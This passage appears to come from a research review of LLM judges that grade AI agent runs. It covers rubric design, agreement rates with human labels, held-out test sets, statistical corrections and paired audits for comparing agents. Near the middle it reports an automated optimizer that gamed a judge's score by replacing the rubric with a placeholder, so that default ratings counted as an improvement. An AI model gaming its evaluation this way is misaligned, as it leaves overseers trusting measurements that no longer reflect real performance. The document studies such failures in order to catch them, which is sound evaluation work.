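Models that write rubrics often add requirements the user never stated. One agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned five of nine points and failed. It earned five of six and passed under the improved rubric, which leaves out the three invented criteria. The improved instructions tell the model to include only what the task needs.

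A rubric can also penalize one mistake twice. Another agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier grades each criterion on the information the agent had at that step, so the agent loses points for choosing the wrong person but not for the lookup. This rule affects only the process score, and the outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong person's net worth.

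Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For example, one user wanted to know the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or to be told if there was no such flight. The judge marks the price criterion as conditional and leaves it out of the score if there was no direct flight.

Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with roughly half of the judge's improvement in kappa, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

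### How often the Universal Verifier agrees with people

These are the judge's results on the outcome, using GPT-5.2 and averaged over three attempts:

| | 140 in-house runs | 106 outside runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| False-success rate | 1% | 8% |
| False-failure rate | 32% | 31% |

The judge is strict. It rejected roughly 26 of the 81 or so in-house runs that succeeded, so using it to measure the agent's success rate would give 40% instead of 58%.

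The outside results are less certain because only about 17 of those runs succeeded. The false-failure rate of 31% comes from about five runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 53%. The judge passed only about seven of the 89 failed runs, but those errors made up more than a third of its roughly 19 passes.

Browserbase, which managed the outside annotators and sells tools that use the judge, writes that false successes fall to "essentially 0%". This claim matches the in-house result but not the result from the annotators Browserbase managed.

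Rosset and colleagues also conclude that the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the outside runs, its kappa is 0.58, slightly above the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57, but the annotators settled the labels behind the 0.58 after reading the judge's verdicts and reasons. Against their earlier labels, which they gave when they had the judge's unscored rubric but not its verdicts or reasons, the judge's kappa was 0.39, well below theirs. The judge rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had earlier labeled as successes.

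Some of the later corrections were clearly right, so 0.39 probably understates how accurate the judge is. To find out by how much, new reviewers could compare the arguments for the competing labels in each dispute without knowing which label the judge supported.

The in-house judge would probably do somewhat worse on new runs of the same kind, because the team developed it on those 140 runs over 32 experiments.

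### A newer model or a better design

Rosset and colleagues also ran the older judges with a newer model and the Universal Verifier with older models. The next table shows the results on the in-house runs. The Universal Verifier's figures come from a separate test, so its GPT-5.2 row differs slightly from the averages above.

| Judge and model | False-success rate | False-failure rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
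| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5 | 5% | 21% | 0.72 |

Switching the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 removed most of its false successes but nearly doubled its false failures. When all three judges used the same model, the Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.15 to 0.35 higher than either older judge's, so its design evidently helps on these runs.

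The size of that advantage is harder to trust. The team tuned only its own judge on these runs, and the in-house annotators followed the same principles that the judge's prompts contain. A new set of runs, labeled by people who didn't help design any of the judges, would be a fairer test.

Agreement still depends on the model used in the new design. Kappa rose from 0.53 with GPT-4o to 0.72 with GPT-5. It was slightly lower with GPT-5.2, which never passed a failed run in this test but rejected more successful ones. Using a rubric written by GPT-5.2 raised kappa by only 0.01 for GPT-4o and by 0.07 for o4-mini, so a good rubric can't fully make up for a model that applies it poorly.

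### An AI agent as the designer

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether an AI research agent could design the judge. They deleted about 2,000 lines of prompts but kept the surrounding code. They gave the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, their design principles and had it try to raise kappa on the in-house runs. The setup automatically reversed any change that increased false successes, and a second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test cases into the prompts.

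The agent leveled off at a kappa of about 0.55 after roughly a day, while the human expert had reached about 0.70 in three weeks. The paper describes the agent's result as 70% of the expert's quality, though 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.70. The agent also had a considerable head start because the expert supplied the code and the principles.

The expert read many failures and drew general rules from them, while the agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases.

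When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts instead, it found further improvements. The most useful one gave the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If a run had earned at least 95% of its rubric points, the judge could fail it only by naming a specific critical problem.

It is unclear how much of the agent's gain over the expert was real. Identical prompts produced kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 because of random variation in the models. The agent once rejected a set of changes, then accepted the same changes after measuring the starting point again. It also used the same 140 runs to choose its improvements and to measure them.

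### Looking beyond the recording

The Universal Verifier works only from a recording. Scripts can inspect the machine itself but may still miss serious errors.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Grades the Graders?* that grading scripts can pass work with serious errors. At Scale AI, which builds training tasks for agents, coding models had written 603 scripts to grade office work, and all of them gave the correct answer full marks. The team then corrupted the most important number in the document for each of 38 tasks, and none of the 38 scripts failed the result. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with so many other checks that the score fell by at most 10.7%.

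Scripts can also be too strict. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that schedules a meeting in a slightly different way scores zero, the same as an agent that makes no attempt. Carefully handwritten scripts may do better than Scale's generated ones, but giving full marks to a correct answer is weak evidence that a script will also reject incorrect answers.

*VeriCUA*, from October 2026, gives a model access to the machine and lets it choose what to check. The judge writes its rubric after finding out which apps are present and where they store their data. The agent's results could therefore influence the criteria, a risk the Universal Verifier avoids by writing its rubric first. *VeriCUA* limits this risk by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the instruction. If the user asked the agent to save a note, the judge may look for it in a particular folder but can't require it to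 be there.

For each criterion, the judge then reads a screen, a file or a database and uses the result to decide what to inspect next. It can't change anything on the machine.

The next table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler graders using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Abstentions count as failure verdicts.

| Environment | Judge with the final screenshot | Generated script | *VeriCUA* | Runs on which *VeriCUA* abstained |
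|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% | 30% |

The judge in the first column is a weak baseline because it received only the instruction and the last screenshot. A judge given the whole recording would probably narrow the gap. On ScienceBoard, the agent failed so often that a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been 76% accurate.

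Access to stored data seems to help. When *VeriCUA* could inspect only the interface on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs. When it could also inspect files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82%, without any more false successes.

The team attributes about 18 of the judge's 28 false successes on OSWorld to errors in the benchmark's script, which served as the reference. Human reviewers would need to confirm this.

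OSReward does have human labels, but only recordings of its runs are available. *VeriCUA* judged 87.2% of these runs correctly, compared with 87.0% for a single request to the same model. On the hard subset, the scores were 70.4% and 57.0%. These figures imply that *VeriCUA* judged about 38 more of the hard runs correctly than the single request did, and about 36 fewer of the others. It also used at least 345,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. It might make sense to use *VeriCUA* only for doubtful runs, but a team would need a way to identify them without knowing the labels.

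*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on personal-assistant tasks. Its judge, SAURON, can search both the final state and the record of the agent's actions. One model proposes a claim and identifies where the evidence is, and a separate check compares the claim with that source. In one case, a saved report listed a user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

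With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON disagreed with annotators on 65 of 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these disagreements, it had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, and only three were about what the evidence showed. On a smaller test set, removing the record of actions lowered the judge's F1 for unmet criteria by 0.15, while removing the separate check lowered it by 0.03. All 100 runs came from one agent, but the results suggest that once a judge has the right evidence, clearer criteria may help more than searching for more evidence.

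### An order of work for building a judge

The evidence supports starting with labels and inputs, and leaving the wording of the prompt until later.

1. Decide what counts as success and have people label some runs before anyone writes the judge's prompt. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends finding one principal domain expert first. This gives the judge a consistent standard, but a second reviewer should label some of the same runs to show where people disagree.
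2. Set aside the test runs.
3. Check what the judge actually receives. Scale's judge gave a perfect financial memo a score of 0.5 because the software had dropped the charts. Adding a model that could read them raised the score to 0.98.
4. Try a simple judge with complete evidence, and give it some deliberately spoiled results as well as good ones. Use scripts for exact facts such as totals and file formats, and let an essential fact fail the whole task if it is wrong.
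5. Read the disagreements and find the cause of each before changing anything. The label may be wrong, the criterion may be unclear, or the judge may lack the evidence. Rewording the prompt can't fix missing evidence.
6. Change one thing at a time, and run each version more than once. Watch false successes and false failures separately.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge passes too many attempts when most of the worked examples in its prompt are passes, and recommends balancing them with failures.

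### Keeping a test set the judge was not tuned on

Tuning a judge can considerably inflate its measured agreement on the items used for tuning. In an example from outside agent evaluation, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used DeepSeek to tune a judge's prompt on 540 labeled items. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.56 on those items but 0.35 on 108 held-out items. Kimi K3, using the same prompt, had a kappa of 0.71 on both sets.

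skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* recommends dividing the labeled runs into three groups. The first 10–20% supply examples for the prompt, 40–45% are for development, and the remaining 40–45% are for a single test at the end. It suggests about 100 runs, half of them successes. That leaves only about 22 successes in the test group. If the judge passed 20 of them, its true recall could still be anywhere from 72% to 97%, so a team that needs a precise figure will need more runs.

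The runs should be split into development and test groups by task, so that all attempts at the same task stay in the same group. Otherwise, a rule written for one attempt may help the judge grade another, and the test will make the judge look better than it is. If the judge will have to grade new agents, the test group should also include an agent that is absent from the development group.

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used such a split at Meta when they had an AI model rewrite a code judge's prompt. They tuned the prompt on 127 tasks, chose the best version on another 85, and tested it on a further 85. Agreement with hidden tests, measured with a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa, rose from 0.36 to 0.60. Only 13 of the patches in the final set were failures, and the judge was compared with test results rather than human reviewers, but it had not been tuned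 on any of those tasks.

Automatic tuning makes a separate test more important, because software can try many changes and exploit any fault in the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the scoring software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system accepted the change as an improvement. A held-out set graded by the same faulty software might not have caught this, so someone also needs to read the winning prompt and a sample of the judge's verdicts.

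If a team revises the judge after a disappointing test score, the test runs become development runs, and the revised judge needs new test runs. The team also needs new runs when the agent changes. Shahidi and colleagues retuned a judge for the current version of a coding agent at Meta, and its agreement with engineers' decisions to merge or abandon changes rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes. On 16 changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02. Both samples are tiny, but a team can't assume that a judge tuned for one version of an agent will work for another.

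## Using a judge to compare agents

Comparing two agents by a judge's verdicts is fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both agents' runs.

### How judge errors distort a difference

An agent's success rate according to the judge follows the same formula as its average reward in reinforcement learning:

judged rate = false-success rate + (recall − false-success rate) × true rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction solves this equation for the true rate. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect.

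true rate = (judged rate − false-success rate) / (recall − false-success rate)

Suppose an old agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and a new one on 65%. The judge passes 90% of each agent's successes, but it also passes 20% of the old agent's failures and 35% of the new agent's.

| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Success rate according to the judge | 62% | 70.75% | 8.75 points |
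| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 60% | 72.5% | 12.5 points |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

If the false-success rate had stayed at 20%, the judged gain would have been 3.5 points instead of the real 5, because turning a failure into a success raises the chance that the judge passes the run by only 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. But the judge also passes an extra 15% of the new agent's failures, which adds 5.25 points to the judged gain.

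Correcting the new agent's rate with the judge's error rates on the old agent divides both parts of the measured difference, the real gain and the bias, by 0.7. This restores the real gain to 5 points but increases the bias from 5.25 points to 7.5, so the corrected estimate is less accurate than the uncorrected one.

The same bias can hide a decline. With these error rates, a new agent that succeeded on only 49% of tasks would get the same 62% score from the judge as the old agent.

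### Successive versions of coding agents

Li measured how much judges' errors differ between real agents. The main data are 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which all use the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions in advance, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and had judges grade every agent's patches for 250 issues. The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the agent's name or the test results. Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable partway through, so the main analysis uses GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges.

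GPT-6 Sol wrongly passed between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and the other two judges' rates varied even more. Agents fail on different issues, which explains some of this variation. But when Li compared failed patches for the same issue, the judges still passed those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A later check with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern, though it used the same 250 issues.

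The study doesn't establish why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. The agents' descriptions of their work can't explain it, because the judges read only the patches. In a separate randomized test, Li added the agent's final message to the judge's input. The share of failed patches that each judge passed changed by no more than 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

New versions are usually stronger than old ones, so this kind of error tends to exaggerate the gain from an upgrade. On average, the judges overstated it by 2.8 points.

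Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 comparisons. In eight of them, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement that the test results couldn't establish, and in three, the verdicts missed an improvement that the tests did establish. The new version had the higher test score in six of the eight, so those upgrades weren't necessarily bad. For the change from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, the tests showed a gain of 4 points, with an interval from −1 to 9, while the judges' verdicts showed gains of 10 to 16. The disagreement is more worrying for a change to the software and settings around Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the test score fell by 0.4 points but two judges' verdicts showed clear gains of 8 and 10 points.

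Reusing old error rates did much more damage. When Li corrected each new version's judged rate with the old version's error rates, the average error in the estimated difference rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. These judges are weak at telling good patches from bad ones, so the correction typically divides by only 0.2 to 0.4, which magnifies both random noise and bias. In simulations where the judge treated all agents alike, noise alone raised the error by about 70%, whereas the error in the real data rose fivefold. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 judged, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the damage depends heavily on the judge.

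This study uses test results as its reference, but METR's maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed their tests. If the tests wrongly fail more patches from stronger agents, the judges would look too lenient toward those agents even when they were right. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches alongside the official fix. Among patches that failed the tests but that most judges had passed, GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23%, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. This is some evidence against such a bias, but GPT-5.5 may share the judges' mistakes. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, who had not labeled any of them when the paper appeared.

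### Customer-service agents

One of Li's judges, GPT-6 Sol, ranked the wrong agent first. On retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, its verdicts put GPT-4o 18 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while database checks put GPT-4o nine points behind.

The shop's policy forbids agents from sending a message and using a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database checks don't test for it, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy, and nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting Claude's successful runs cited this rule. A strict supervisor might agree with the judge, so a team has to decide whether such rules count before it compares agents.

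Bodhwani and colleagues ran 25 configurations of 14 models on tau2-bench and compared a judge's ranking with the benchmark's own reward, which depends mostly on database checks. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps. Teams most often need to decide between these close pairs, which made up 30% of all pairs but 55% of pairs among the better half of the agents.

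Some of that 31% may not be due to judge errors. Each configuration had only about 150 conversations, so the reward itself could rank two agents in the wrong order when they are a few points apart.

Averaging four judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs of agents wrong. When the team instead declined to rank pairs whose judged difference was within sampling noise, the error rate on the remaining pairs fell to 15%.

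Human ratings don't help either if they measure something other than task completion. Three people rated their satisfaction with 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcome. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3%). The raters weren't trying to judge success, so this doesn't show that people are bad at judging it. But a judge that closely matches satisfaction ratings could be useless for choosing the agent that completes more tasks.

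### Can error rates carry over from one agent to another?

Reusing a judge's error rates avoids labeling every new agent's runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues for correction and provides confidence intervals for the corrected rate. It also shows that, under an assumption about the judge, the correction stays valid when the labeled answers differ from the ones being evaluated. Fiedler (2026) explains the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*: the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. The coding judges clearly violated it.

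Fiedler shows that the correction can fail badly, using an example from exam questions rather than agent runs. On biology questions, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge built on Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The interval around the corrected estimate, from 19 to 49 points behind, was entirely on the wrong side of zero.

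Checking whether the judge seems equally good on both models isn't enough to rule out a misleading comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the same judge showed no statistically clear difference in quality between them. Applying a shared correction to both models still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reports a more encouraging result. Huang used AgentRewardBench to train a statistical model that turns a judge's verdict into a probability that the experts would pass the run. The model made predictions for each of four agents in turn after training on the other three. For every agent, its predictions were closer to the experts' labels than the raw verdicts were, whether the verdicts came from a GPT-4o-mini judge or the rule-based graders.

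This is consistent with Li, who found on the same benchmark that reusing error rates raised the average error in the estimated difference between two agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Huang measured how close each prediction was to the label, which penalizes a cautious probability such as 70% much less than a confident wrong verdict. Predictions can therefore improve for every agent while the estimated difference between two agents becomes less accurate.

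### How many labels a judge can save

A safer method is to label some runs from each current agent and use the judge to make those labels go further. This is called *prediction-powered inference*. For a single agent, the estimate is

success rate in the labeled runs + w × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the labeled runs)

If the judge passes a smaller share of the other runs than of the labeled ones, the labeled sample was probably a bit too easy, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight w sets how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. Because the labeled runs are a random sample, a consistently lenient judge raises its pass rates on the labeled runs and the other runs equally, and the bias cancels out.

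To see the benefit, suppose people label 100 runs of the new agent from the earlier example, and the judge also grades a very large number of its other runs.

| Method | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates from the same labels | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 3.9 points |

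The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate here than ignoring the judge. With the best weight, the judge reduces the number of labels needed by about a third.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the labels. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many runs it grades.

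The limit doesn't apply when judging a task is much easier than doing it. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with reviewers on about 90% of the OSReward runs, while the agents succeeded on only 43%. Its error rates on those runs imply a factor of up to 2.7. As agents improve, the limit will apply to more comparisons unless judges improve too.

Judges save less when measuring the difference between two agents. In Li's results, the average savings factor fell from 1.64 for a single success rate to 1.30 for a difference on AgentRewardBench, and from 1.13 to 1.08 on SWE-bench. Two versions of an agent get the same result on most tasks, so the difference between their success rates depends on the few tasks where their results differ. The judges were also worse at telling successes from failures on those tasks.

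### A paired audit

Li recommends basing the decision on a *paired audit*, in which people or tests grade both agents on the same tasks. With human reviewers, it could work like this:

1. Run both current agents on the same tasks under the same settings. Settings can matter more than the choice of agent. Huang found that the success rate of o4-mini on tau2-bench's telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test.
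2. Draw a random sample of tasks. Have the same reviewers label both agents' runs on each task, without knowing which agent produced which run or what the judge decided.
3. Score each task as +1 if only the new agent succeeded, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is the estimated gain.
4. Calculate an interval for the gain, using the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks to narrow it if they help.
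5. Repeat the audit with new labels when the agent changes.

For example, a team has 480 tasks and labels 80 of them. Among the labeled tasks, the new agent alone succeeds on 14 and the old agent alone on 10, so the estimated gain is 5 points, with an interval from about −7 to 17. The judge scores the new agent 12.5 points higher than the old one on the labeled tasks but 7.5 points higher on the other 400. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate becomes 5 + 0.3 × (7.5 − 12.5), or 3.5 points.

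A team can't decide whether to release the new agent from an interval that wide. The next table shows how many tasks a team needs to label to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference on future tasks of the same kind. It uses Li's formula and assumes that the agents' results differ on a quarter of tasks. The last column assumes a judge as useful as the typical one on AgentRewardBench.

| True difference | Tasks to label without a judge | Tasks to label with a judge |
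|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 778 | 613 |
| 10 points | 188 | 149 |
| 15 points | 79 | 63 |
| 20 points | 41 | 32 |

Each task needs two labels. Labeling took 47 minutes per run in OSReward. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,200 hours of human work without a judge and 960 with one. The smallest audits are also less reliable than the formula implies. With 20 labeled tasks, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, so Li suggests labeling at least 40 or so tasks.

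Many published differences between agents are too small to show which agent is better, even without a judge's errors. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which is graded by tests, and gave each software project equal weight. Only five pairs had a clear winner, and none did after correcting for the number of comparisons. On AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o-mini judge and the experts rank different agents first, but the top two agents are only about one point apart by the experts' labels.

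Using the judge's verdicts to choose which tasks to label doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. In Li's simulations on SWE-bench, labeling more of the tasks on which the judge gave the two agents different verdicts produced slightly wider intervals than labeling a random sample of the same size.

Some teams keep a fixed set of old labeled runs and have the judge regrade them regularly. This can show that the judge has changed, but not that it makes new mistakes on a new agent's runs. Bodhwani and colleagues also recommend a new audit when the judge or the simulated customer changes, when the mix of candidate agents shifts, or when the candidates are close.

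### When a judge alone is enough

A judge alone can detect large differences between agents, so it is useful for discarding weak candidates or catching a badly broken version. In the tau2-bench study, the judge almost never chose the worse agent when the true gap was more than 10 points.

A team doesn't know the true gap, though, and a large judged gap doesn't guarantee the right order. GPT-6 Sol scored Claude and GPT-4o 18 points apart, but in the wrong order. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee the right order either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the labels 90% of the time could overstate one agent's success rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. In the worst case, such a judge is only certain to rank two agents correctly if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points.

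If we know the judge's error rates on several similar agents, we can use a less pessimistic rule. Suppose the false-success rate and recall each vary by no more than 10 points from agent to agent. As long as the judge passes successes more often than failures, these variations can create a judged gap of at most 10 points between two equally good agents. A judged gap of 18 points, measured on enough tasks to rule out chance, would then mean that the higher-scoring agent is better. The rule fails if the new agent does something the earlier ones didn't, as Claude did when it combined messages with tool calls. Reading some of the runs that the judge passed and failed for each agent is a quick way to look for such a difference.

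For smaller gaps, the judge can help a team decide which versions to audit. If the versions are so close that an audit would cost more than choosing the wrong one, the team can reasonably choose based on price or speed.
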